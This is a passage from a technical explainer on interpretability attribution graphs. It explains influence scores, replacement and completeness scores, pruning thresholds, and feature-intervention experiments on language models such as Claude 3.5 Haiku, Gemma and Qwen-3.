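There is a more intuitive way to read the scores. Start at L and step backwards to one of its inputs, picking each input with a probability equal to its share. From there, step back again in the same way, and stop at a node that has no inputs. In the example, six different walks are possible:

| Walk | Probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| L, T | 0.25 | 1 |
| L, F1, T | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 2 |
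| L, F1, E | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 2 |
| L, F2, E | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 2 |
| L, F2, F1, T | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3 | 3 |
| L, F2, F1, E | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075 | 3 |

The influence of a node is the probability that the walk passes through it. F1 lies on four of the walks, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.075, which add up to 0.625. Influence always equals this probability because the entry of $A^k$ for a logit and a node is the probability that the walk is at that node after $k$ steps, and summing over $k$ gives the expected number of visits. In a graph without cycles, the walk can pass through a node at most once, so this number equals the probability of a visit. With several logits, the walk starts at one chosen at random in proportion to the token probabilities.

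A node's influence therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if every path to the output goes through the node. The scores usually add up to more than 1. Each step of a walk reaches exactly one node, so the sum of the scores is the average number of steps, or the mean path length. In the example, the scores sum to 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.125. The table gives the same figure, since a quarter of all walks take one step, 37.5% take two and 37.5% take three. Cumulative influence is a percentage of the total, so a program has to divide the scores by this sum to compute it.

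One walk can pass through several features, so adding their scores can count the same walk more than once. The scores of F1 and F2 add up to 1.125, but only 75% of walks pass through at least one of them, because 37.5% pass through both. For the same reason, adding up the scores of a supernode's features can overstate the group's importance.

The overlap is largest when features form a chain. If seven features for the same concept activate one another in sequence and each receives all its input from the one before, every walk that enters the chain at the top passes through all seven. Each feature then gets the same score that a single feature in their place would get. If a model repeats a concept from layer to layer, near-copies of one feature can therefore fill the top of the ranking.

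### The replacement score and the completeness score

Every walk in a complete graph ends at a token or at an error node. Features account for the whole path from the prompt to the output if the walk ends at a token, but the explanation stops at the error node if it ends there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how often walks end at error nodes.

The *replacement score* is the probability that the walk ends at a token. Lindsey and colleagues calculate it as the total influence of the token embeddings divided by the total influence of the token embeddings and error nodes. In the example, it is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75.

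*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives a different definition, the fraction of paths from embeddings to logits that pass only through features. The two definitions agree as long as "fraction" means the fraction of total path strength, because an error node has no inputs and can only start a path. In the example, three of the six paths start at T, but they account for 75% of the strength.

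The *completeness score* looks at single steps. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of those inputs that does not come from error nodes, and then averages these shares with the nodes' influence as weights. The logit itself has a weight of 1. In the example:

- F1 has a weight of 0.625, and 0.8 of its input comes from T.
- F2 has a weight of 0.5, and 0.75 of its input comes from F1.
- L has a weight of 1 and receives nothing directly from E.

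The score is (0.625 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 1) / 2.125, or about 0.88. If a program also counted T and E, which have no inputs, as nodes with no error input, the result would be 0.92. Completeness scores from different programs are therefore comparable only if the programs treat nodes without inputs the same way.

The random walk shows how the two scores are related. Completeness is the proportion of steps that do not lead to an error node. A walk can take at most one step to an error node, because it ends there. If $R$ is the replacement score and $D$ the mean path length, the completeness score $C$ is

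$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{D}$$

In the example, this again gives 1 − 0.25 / 2.125 ≈ 0.88. A walk that passes through five features and ends at an error node counts as a failure in the replacement score, but five of its six steps count as successes in the completeness score. Completeness can therefore be high in a graph with long paths even if most of them end at error nodes, and a fall in the replacement score changes completeness by only a fraction of that amount.

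Friedman and Song measured such a fall in 20 trials. In each trial, they edited Gemma-2-2B's weights to change one fact, then built graphs of the edited model with a CLT trained on the original. On prompts about the changed fact, the median fall was about 0.3 in the replacement score but only about 0.06 in the completeness score. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects. The features could not describe the edited fact, so its computation moved into the error nodes. A researcher who checked only the completeness score might have missed most of this effect.

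The scores also depend on things other than feature quality. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* evaluates graphs of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with conversation length, and the paper's proposed explanations are untested. Comparing scores across prompts of very different lengths is therefore risky.

Limiting the number of features also lowers the replacement score, even if the transcoder reconstructs the MLPs perfectly, because features without computed inputs count as errors. *DifFRACT* adds "truncation-error nodes" for these features.

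Neuronpedia uses the same two names for scores computed on the groups of features a user has selected, according to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. These scores count only influence through the selected features as explained. A low score may mean that the user selected too few features, even if the full graph scores high.

None of these versions accounts for whether anyone understands the features. A graph full of polysemantic features could have a replacement score of 1.

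### Do cross-layer transcoders give better graphs?

Cross-layer transcoders should do well on these measures, because they can collapse a chain of similar features into one. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues computed how much of the tokens' influence reaches the output within one step, within two steps, and so on. In the five-node example, the amounts within one, two and three steps are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.75. Dividing these by the replacement score of 0.75 gives 33%, 60% and 100%. The average path from the token has 2.07 steps, slightly fewer than the 2.125 for all walks, because it excludes paths that start at error nodes.

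The comparison used unpruned graphs for 260 short passages, with 10 million features in each kind of dictionary. The paper describes shorter paths as one of the CLT's most important advantages. The average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps are for the capital-city analogy prompt alone.

For the two scores, Ameisen and colleagues also give figures for one pair of graphs, on a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

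| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The replacement scores are far apart, while the completeness scores are almost equal. Provided that completeness here covers only nodes with inputs, the scores suggest that the gap comes from a difference in path length. A single step leads to an error node with a probability of 0.20 in the CLT graph and 0.22 in the per-layer graph. The shares of walks that end at an error node are 0.39 and 0.63, respectively, which implies mean path lengths of about 2.0 and 2.9 steps. On this prompt, the CLT's features leave out almost as much at each step as the per-layer features do, but its paths are shorter and so have fewer opportunities to reach an error node.

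Ameisen and colleagues report that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the two scores across the full evaluation set more than any other change to the method. Larger dictionaries also helped, with diminishing returns.

Lindsey and colleagues found a smaller advantage for CLTs in GPT-2. On 260 prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of active features, but the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern.

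The gap is probably smaller partly because the two studies matched the dictionaries differently. Ameisen and colleagues gave both kinds the same number of features, which gives the CLT many more output weights. Lindsey and colleagues roughly matched the number of parameters, so their CLTs had only a quarter as many features. GPT-2 small also has only 12 layers, so there is less room for long chains that a CLT could shorten.

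The same experiments show that better reconstruction doesn't always raise the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues tested per-layer transcoders with an added *skip connection*, a linear map from the MLP's input directly to its output. These reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary per-layer transcoders with the same number of active features, but on GPT-2 their replacement scores were generally lower. The researchers suspect that the skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the linear map contributes counts as an improvement in reconstruction error, but only the part that originates in tokens rather than in earlier errors counts toward the replacement score.

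## What does a cumulative influence score mean, and what does pruning by it remove?

To compute cumulative influence, a program sorts the nodes from most to least influential, adds up their scores from the top, and divides each running total by the sum of all scores. If $I_1$ is the highest influence in a graph of $n$ nodes, the cumulative influence at rank $k$ is

$$Q_k = \frac{I_1 + I_2 + \cdots + I_k}{I_1 + I_2 + \cdots + I_n}$$

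The scores in the five-node example add up to 2.125, which gives:

| Rank | Node | Influence | Running total | Cumulative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | F1 | 0.625 | 1.375 | 0.65 |
| 3 | F2 | 0.5 | 1.875 | 0.88 |
| 4 | E | 0.25 | 2.125 | 1.00 |

The two scores rank the nodes in opposite order, so T has the highest influence and the lowest cumulative influence. F2 holds only 24% of the total influence. Its cumulative influence of 0.88, which is easy to misread as a high score, also includes the 65% held by the two nodes ranked above it.

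*Pruning* keeps the top of the ranking down to a chosen threshold and removes the rest. Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes at 0.8 by default and then prune the remaining edges at 0.98. They call these values arbitrary and picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

### Which nodes survive the cut?

Whether pruning at a threshold of 0.8 keeps F2 depends on how the program treats the node that crosses the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode for nodes keeps those with a cumulative influence of at most 0.8, which leaves only T and F1, with 65% of the influence. The other possible rule is to keep the smallest group of top-ranked nodes that reaches 80%, which includes F2 and holds 88%. Their pseudocode for edges follows this rule.

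The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues appears to use the second rule for nodes as well. Hanna and Ameisen, who built their graphs with it, describe taking the minimum number of top nodes whose influence sums to 80%. The library's command-line documentation describes the option as keeping nodes with cumulative influence at or above the threshold. That description makes sense only if the threshold applies to the group as a whole. Applied to each node separately, it would keep F2 and E and remove the two most influential nodes.

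In a graph with fifty nodes, the choice of rule normally affects whether one node is kept. The choice matters more when influence is concentrated. If the top node held 85% of the total influence, the published pseudocode would remove every node.

Logit nodes must be exempt from pruning under either rule. They have no outgoing edges, so their influence is zero and they come last in the ranking, with a cumulative influence of 1.00. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would delete these nodes, which are the outputs the graph is supposed to explain.

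Tokens and error nodes also have influence, but methods differ in whether they rank them. Ameisen and colleagues rank all nodes together. *DifFRACT* keeps every error node and ranks only features and inputs, separately for each of the diffusion model's streams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* ranks only features. In the example, ranking only features would change the cumulative scores of F1 and F2 from 0.65 and 0.88 to 0.56 and 1.00. Two researchers who both keep "80% of the influence" may therefore be using different totals.

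Ranking error nodes together with features means that a poor transcoder can produce a smaller graph, which a reader could mistake for a simpler mechanism. Suppose pruning keeps the top-ranked nodes until their total influence reaches 80%. If a few large error nodes at the top of the ranking hold 30%, features and tokens have to supply only another 50%.

### Cumulative scores in graph files

The file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives each node an optional field called "influence", which almost certainly holds the cumulative score rather than the node's own influence. The website uses this field to decide which nodes to show at a given threshold, such as 0.8. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, hardly any node's own influence comes near 0.8, so that threshold would be useless if the field held individual scores.

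Sorting such a file from highest to lowest therefore puts the least influential nodes first. A node's own share is its cumulative score minus that of the node ranked just above it in influence. For E, this is 1.00 − 0.88 = 0.12. The subtraction works only if no node between the two is missing from the file.

The two scores can get mixed up, as in *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to infer whether code written by a language model is correct. It prunes each graph at 0.8 using the cumulative scores that its pruning routine returns. It then averages those scores over the surviving nodes as a summary of "saliency", and sums them over the surviving error nodes to estimate how much of the computation the features leave unexplained.

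If the scores are cumulative, as described, neither the sum nor the average measures what it is meant to. An error node that only just makes the cutoff adds almost 0.8 to the sum, while one near the top of the ranking might add 0.05. The average mostly reflects how concentrated the influence is. If influence is spread evenly over many nodes, their cumulative scores run evenly from 0 to 0.8 and average about 0.4. If the first node holds half of the influence, all the others score above 0.5 and the average rises. The sum and average could still help predict whether code is correct, but a high value does not indicate influential nodes.

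### How edge pruning works

Even a small set of nodes can have thousands of edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues score an edge by multiplying the source's share of the target's input by the target's influence on the output:

$$\text{edge score}(s \to t) = A_{ts}\,I_t$$

For edges into a logit, the token's probability replaces $I_t$. The edge score is the probability that the random walk takes that step. The edge from F1 to F2 scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the edge from F2 to L scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The program sorts the edges by score and keeps the top ones until their scores add up to 98% of the total.

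The pseudocode recalculates all shares after removing nodes. If pruning removes the error node E from the example, T supplies all of F1's input and F1 supplies all of F2's. T's influence rises from 0.75 to 1, as though the features explained everything. A replacement score computed from these shares would also be 1, even though a quarter of the walks in the full graph end at E. Scores for a pruned graph are meaningful only if the program counts the removed inputs as missing.

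With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes, since a graph with a tenth of the nodes has only about a hundredth as many possible connections. The edge threshold then removes roughly four-fifths of the remaining edges, but the removed edges hold only 2% of the total edge score.

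*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule and prunes edges whose raw weight is close to zero. Raw weights can rank edges differently from edge scores. In the five-node graph, the edge from F1 to F2 has a raw weight of 3 and the edge from F2 to L has a raw weight of 2, but the edge from F2 to L has the higher edge score. Raw weights also depend on the scale of the target's inputs, so a feature with large inputs keeps many edges even if it barely affects the output, while one with small inputs can lose all of them.

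### How many nodes does a threshold leave?

Small changes in the threshold make a large difference to what a researcher sees. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these figures:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 more nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17, presumably because inputs from removed nodes count as unexplained.

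The first 27 nodes hold about 70% of the influence, an average of 2.6% each. The 82 nodes with cumulative scores between 0.8 and 0.9 average about 0.12% each, and the 99 nodes between 0.9 and 0.95 average only about 0.05%, so no single node in the tail looks worth keeping.

Groups of nodes in the tail might still matter, however. Researchers combine similar features into supernodes, but usually after pruning, which scores each feature separately. Forty features for the same concept with 0.12% each would together hold nearly 5% of the influence, almost twice the average among the top 27 nodes, yet pruning at the default threshold would remove all forty. This problem is more likely with a transcoder that splits concepts into many narrow features.

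*DifFRACT* merges nodes before pruning. Its graphs start with around 10,000 nodes because each feature has a separate node at every position in the image. Merging each feature's nodes across positions leaves about 900 to 1,000, which the program then ranks. A feature that contributes a little at many positions can therefore survive pruning, even if each of its separate nodes would have fallen below the cut.

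Another way to get a small graph is to train a transcoder with fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches by training transcoders to different levels of sparsity and pruning their graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, graphs with no pruning had lower replacement scores than graphs with some, but too much pruning also lowered the scores. The researchers recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, or 50 to 100 per token for a graph with 10 per token. They judged the results by replacement score, so the advice is about preserving influence and may not hold for other measures of a good explanation.

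### Why 80% of the influence is not 80% of the behaviour

In their main text, Ameisen and colleagues write that the default settings reduce "the behavior explained" by only 20%. They are more cautious in their appendix, where they write that the thresholds can be read as a percentage of lost influence only "very roughly speaking". This caution is justified even if only influence matters, because a path is intact only if every node on it survives pruning.

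The two percentages differ in the example. Under the rule in the pseudocode, pruning at 0.8 leaves T and F1, with 65% of the influence. The only walks that avoid the removed nodes are the direct step from L to T, with probability 0.25, and the walk from L through F1 to T, with probability 0.2, so 45% of the walks survive. Pruning also removes the strongest single path in the graph, T→F1→F2→L.

There is an upper limit to this loss. The share of walks that pass through at least one removed node can't exceed the sum of the removed nodes' influence scores. Since all scores together add up to the mean path length $D$, pruning at cumulative influence $Q$ breaks at most

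$$(1 - Q)\,D$$

of the walks. The loss is smaller when several removed nodes lie on the same walks. For the two "telephone" graphs, which have mean path lengths of about 2.0 and 2.9 steps, removing 20% of the influence could break up to 40% of the walks in the cross-layer graph and up to 58% in the per-layer graph. With a mean path length of five steps, the limit is 100%.

A threshold of 0.8 is therefore stricter for some graphs than for others. If F1 were a chain of seven near-copies, each with F1's influence of 0.625, total influence would rise from 2.125 to 5.875, and T and the copies would hold 87% of it. Even the rule that keeps the smallest group reaching 80% would then remove F2, although it kept F2 in the original graph and F2's influence on the output would still be 0.5. Pruned graphs from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can thus differ at the same threshold because of repetition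 alone.

Influence is also only a proxy for behaviour. Because the calculation ignores signs, a source with a small share of the influence can have a large effect on a logit. Suppose a logit receives contributions of +6 and −5, for a net input of 1. Removing a source that supplies 1 of the +6 takes away only 9% of the unsigned total of 11, but it reduces the net input to zero. Pruning doesn't run the model, so a researcher can't tell from the threshold alone whether the remaining features would be enough to produce the answer.

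### Thresholds and caps in recent studies

Even so, the default of 0.8 has become a convention. *CodeCircuit* uses it, as do three other studies from 2026 with different models and aims. One of them, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), traces how Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models store, update and retrieve facts for an AI agent.

| Study | Nodes kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
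| Hanna and Ameisen | top 80% of influence, from at most 7,500 features | top 98% |
| Mao and colleagues | top 80% of influence, from at most 4,096 features | top 95% |
| *DifFRACT* | top 80% of feature and input influence in each stream, and all error nodes | top 98% |

The circuit-tracer command line uses an edge threshold of 98% by default, while the example in the circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 95%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* sets a higher node threshold of 0.95, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. It can keep more features because software then groups them into 30 to 50 supernodes.

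Feature caps remove nodes before the threshold applies, so the percentage refers to the influence of the nodes that remain. If a cap excluded features with 10% of the influence, 80% of the remainder would be about 72% of the original total. Whether a cap removes anything depends mainly on prompt length. At around a hundred active features per token, a cap of 4,096 covers every active feature in a prompt of about 40 tokens, and a cap of 7,500 does so for about 75 tokens. Mao and colleagues' prompts contain instructions along with conversations or stored facts, so they probably far exceed the limit.

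Many studies select features again after pruning. Mao and colleagues built 200 graphs for each memory operation and model, counted how often each feature recurred, and kept between 50 and 200 recurrent features. A feature that always ranks just below the pruning threshold gets a count of zero, while one that always ranks just above it gets the maximum count. The threshold can therefore affect conclusions about a whole dataset, even though it was designed to make single graphs readable.

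Their main experiments ablated only the top ten of these recurrent features. To test how much this limit mattered, the researchers varied the number of features they ablated for the operation that extracts facts from a conversation. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the model's answer than ablating random features did. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the difference was 0.70 with ten features and 0.72 with a hundred. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36. Ten features captured nearly all of the measured effect in the smaller model but less than two thirds of it in the larger one, so a fixed number of features isn't comparable between models, just as a fixed percentage of influence isn't comparable between graphs.

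## How are influence scores tested by changing features in the model?

Every score described so far comes from an unmodified run of the model. To test a score, a researcher changes a feature's activation, runs the original model again on the same prompt, and measures how later features and the output respond. Suppressing a feature with high influence should change the output more than suppressing one with low influence. However, some interventions give results that match the graph no matter what the model does, and others depend on settings the researcher picks after seeing the results.

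### Three ways to change a feature

Hanna and Ameisen describe the basic operation for per-layer transcoders. The researcher computes the feature activations $z$ for one MLP, changes some of them to get $z'$, and adds the resulting difference to the MLP's output:

$$\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

The original MLP still runs, so the part of its output that the features don't reconstruct remains. Changing one feature's activation from $a_s$ to $M a_s$ adds the vector $(M - 1)\,a_s d_s$.

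*Ablation* uses $M = 0$, which removes the feature's contribution. *Steering* with $M = -1$ subtracts that contribution a second time, which doubles the change. Ameisen and colleagues often need negative multiples to change the model's prediction noticeably. They suspect that their interventions reach only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working when the features are set to zero. But feature activations are never negative in an ordinary run, so negative steering puts the model in a state it would not normally reach, and part of its response may be a reaction to that state.

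Researchers can also switch on an inactive feature. Multiplying its activation would leave it at zero, so they have to set it to an absolute value. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes an experiment with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", and in the graph the Dallas features activate Texas features on the way to that answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found on a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

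Suppressing the Texas features could show only that the answer depends on them, while swapping them for another state's features also shows that the later steps can work with a different state. Some swaps needed stronger activations, and in those cases the new features did not represent a U.S. state. The researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

In the circuit-tracer library, Hanna and colleagues specify an intervention by its layer, token position, feature number and new activation. The library returns the new feature activations and logits, so a researcher can check the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

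### Why a cross-layer feature can count twice

A feature from a per-layer transcoder writes to one MLP output, so a change to the feature only has to be added there. A cross-layer feature writes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Ameisen and colleagues advise against adding its decoder vector at each of those layers while the model runs, because this can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a CLT feature writes 4 units to the MLP output at layer 2 and 3 units to the MLP output at layer 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP might produce its 3 units in response to the 4 units from layer 2. In that case, the CLT attributes both outputs to a single early feature, although the layer-2 output caused the layer-3 output.

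A researcher who wants to double this feature adds 4 units at layer 2, for a total of 8. If the layer-3 MLP responds in proportion, its output rises from 3 to 6. The researcher then adds the feature's 3 units for that layer and gets 9 instead of the 6 that doubling should give. Over many layers, the excess can grow considerably.

### Constrained and iterative patching

To avoid double counting, Ameisen and colleagues use *constrained patching*:

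1. Run the model normally and store its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer in the range, add the change in what the feature writes there to the stored MLP output.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range clamped to these new values and the attention patterns frozen.
4. Let the MLPs after the range respond as usual, and compare later features and logits with those from the normal run.

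In the example, this fixes the two outputs at 8 and 6. The layer-3 MLP can't add its own response, because the clamped value replaces whatever it would have computed.

Clamping also blocks effects that a researcher might want to see. Suppose the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the steered feature is in layer 1. The researcher can measure how a layer 3 feature's activation changes in response to its new input, but the clamped values at layers 4 and 5 overwrite some or all of that change's effects there. If the range extended to the last layer, every MLP output would be fixed in advance, and the experiment would no longer test how the model responds. If the range ends early, the steered feature's outputs to later layers are missing unless the model produces them itself. So no single range captures a feature's entire effect.

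*Iterative patching* recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so each layer's features reflect the changes in earlier layers. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but the replacement model computes them, not the original model. Errors also build up through repeated encoding and decoding, so a surprising result may come from the transcoder rather than the model. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking graphs because its changes are more precise. The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option.

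The library has a third mode, *direct-effects patching*, which holds all other features fixed.

| Method | Other features | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching | blocked from changing MLP outputs inside the range, free to respond after it | whether the original model passes on a precise change as the graph predicts |
| Iterative patching | recomputed inside the range | the wider effect of a feature, as far as the transcoder is accurate |
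| Direct-effects patching | fixed throughout | how much of the effect needs no other feature |

Comparing a direct-effects run with an unrestricted one can reveal steps that are missing from the graph. Hanna and Ameisen tried this with Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. They built ten sentences that stop just before the measure word. The graphs contained features for the coming noun, but often none that promoted the specific measure word.

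One experiment replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another and checked whether the measure word changed to match. It did in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models. When all other features were held fixed, the effect was about half as large. The other half must have passed through later MLPs, even where the transcoders had no feature for that step.

### Which results does the method guarantee?

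With attention patterns frozen, an experiment can hardly fail to confirm a direct edge. If the patching range covers all the layers between a source and a target, and normalisation stays the same, the target's pre-activation changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M - 1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

This is the edge-weight calculation multiplied by a constant. For the edge with weight 2.2 in the earlier two-head example, steering the source with $M = -1$ lowers the target's pre-activation by 4.4, whether or not the transcoder describes the model well.

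Suppose that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of a token. When a researcher suppresses A, the fall in B comes "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so the test is whether C and the token's logit fall too. Either might not, because mechanisms missing from the graph could outweigh the predicted effect, or the original model might not pass the change from B to C at all. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

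Node influence adds up paths of many steps, so an experiment that confirms only direct edges doesn't test the part of the score that comes from longer paths.

The test is stricter when attention patterns are free to change. The graph is built with these patterns frozen, so an experiment that also freezes them can't show whether doing so makes the graph's predictions wrong. When the patterns aren't frozen, the intervention may change where later heads attend, which can weaken, strengthen or reverse the predicted effect.

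Hanna and Ameisen found a case where much of the effect ran through attention. In Qwen-3 models completing rhyming couplets, they found features that become active shortly before the end of a line. When they set these features to −5 times their original values in the second line, the share of successful rhymes fell below 20% in all but the smallest model. The test used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed.

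To find out why, the researchers recorded the attention patterns while strongly suppressing the features. They picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line, which holds the rhyme information, dropped the most. They then redirected the attention of only those heads, without changing any features. Rhyming again fell far below its original 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. An experiment with frozen attention would not have detected this effect.

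### Why researchers change features in groups

Several features often have the same role on a prompt. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. These differences don't matter for completing the acronym, which requires only the initial "D". Ameisen and colleagues combine the three into a supernode and suppress them together. Suppressing only one would leave the other two to supply the same information, so a small effect could mean either that the feature is unimportant or that it has substitutes.

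Researchers group features by the text that activates them, the tokens they promote, or the edges they share, depending on the claim being tested. Ideally, the features in a group promote one another and have effects of the same sign on later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also relies on human experts to group features.

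A supernode graph also needs new edge weights. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average:

$$A_{TS} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

$A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose one target feature receives all its input from outside the group, half of it from $S$. Another receives 40% of its input from outside, including the 10% that comes from $S$. The edge from $S$ is therefore (1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 1.4 ≈ 0.39, while a plain average would give 0.3. The weighting gives less weight to features that mostly repeat what others in their group have received.

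### The acronym example

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's initial in its position in the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues label these features by their output, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These features lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which promote the final token.

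The researchers suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to −1 times their original values. They recorded each other supernode's total activation as a fraction of its normal level. Suppressing the features for a word lowered the activation of the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered the activation of "say DA_", which combines a letter from each word.

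The fall in the single-letter features is weak evidence because it probably comes mostly from direct edges. The result for "say DA_" is stronger evidence to the extent that the change reached it through the single-letter features.

Suppressing the "say _A" supernode at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the logit for "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the supernode containing only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and to its acting on the output indirectly, through "say DA_". Suppressing it at a strength of −5 did have an effect.

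By the earlier formula, the change is $-2a_s d_s$ at −1 and $-6a_s d_s$ at −5, so the second intervention is three times as large. The result at −5 shows that the model's output can respond to this feature, but not that the feature contributes much at its normal activation. Reporting only that result would make "say _A" look more important than it is on this prompt.

### How much freedom does the researcher have?

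The choices of steering strength, layer range and grouping can each affect the result of the acronym experiment. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They tried different end layers for the layer range and used the one with the largest effect on the logit.

Picking the largest effect biases the test towards the hypothesis. Even if a group of features has no consistent effect, and the logit moves slightly up or down with each of ten ranges, the largest fall may look convincing. A fair comparison would run the same search on a control group of other features.

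The graph can also be used to predict how the effect of steering changes with the range. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of steering them to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended towards the last layer, because a longer range blocks more of the intermediate steps. Predicting how the effect varies across ranges is a harder test than predicting a fall at the best range.

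Repeating an intervention at different token positions can serve as a similar check. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They suppressed these features and switched on one for "green", then tried the same intervention at other positions. The intervention affected the final word only at the line break. If strong steering had forced the word "green" into the output, it should have worked at other positions too.

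Explanations made after seeing a result need particular caution. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95, and Ameisen and colleagues traced separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Both results fit the general prediction that the last digit would change while the rest of the sum stayed the same, but only the first fit the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

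Fixing some choices in advance leaves less room for explanations fitted to the results afterward. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped features before measuring any effects. *DifFRACT* inspected roughly 2,000 features and about 150 graphs, and kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. Neither rule sets how strongly to steer or what size of effect would count as a failure.

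### Testing for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen fixed more of these choices by defining beforehand what they were looking for. They say that a model engages in *latent planning* only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
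- In *backward planning*, it also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

A feature for "Austin" that is active after "The capital of Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later, which would meet the forward condition. To meet the backward condition, it would also have to cause the model to write "is" in between, which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

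The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test because it depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which require "an". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote them where necessary. They selected planning features by a rule instead of by hand. A feature had to be active on the last token of the prompt and either promote the planned word or respond to it in at least five of its ten strongest examples.

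The earlier ablations made a correct "an" less likely. The researchers also took the examples in which a model had chosen the wrong article and multiplied its planning features by five. As predicted, this greatly improved performance when the correct article was "an". Neither intervention had much effect when it was "a", and boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The intervention strengths were the same for every model.

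Hanna and Ameisen had already used the graphs to measure how much of the influence between the prompt and the output passed through the planning features. For "an", this share tended to be larger when the model chose correctly, while for "a" the pattern was weaker and reversed. The share was small in every case, probably because much of the influence runs through features that promote both articles equally. Features with a small share of the influence can therefore still have a large effect on the choice between two answers.

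The interventions had little effect in a Spanish version with "el" and "la", apparently because the models had few planning features for these sentences.

The test on couplets gave more mixed results. At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at 7 times their original values. They found these strengths by manual search, so this test was less constrained than the one with articles. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which supports the idea that they plan ahead. For comparison, the larger model normally rhymes in about 60% of cases.

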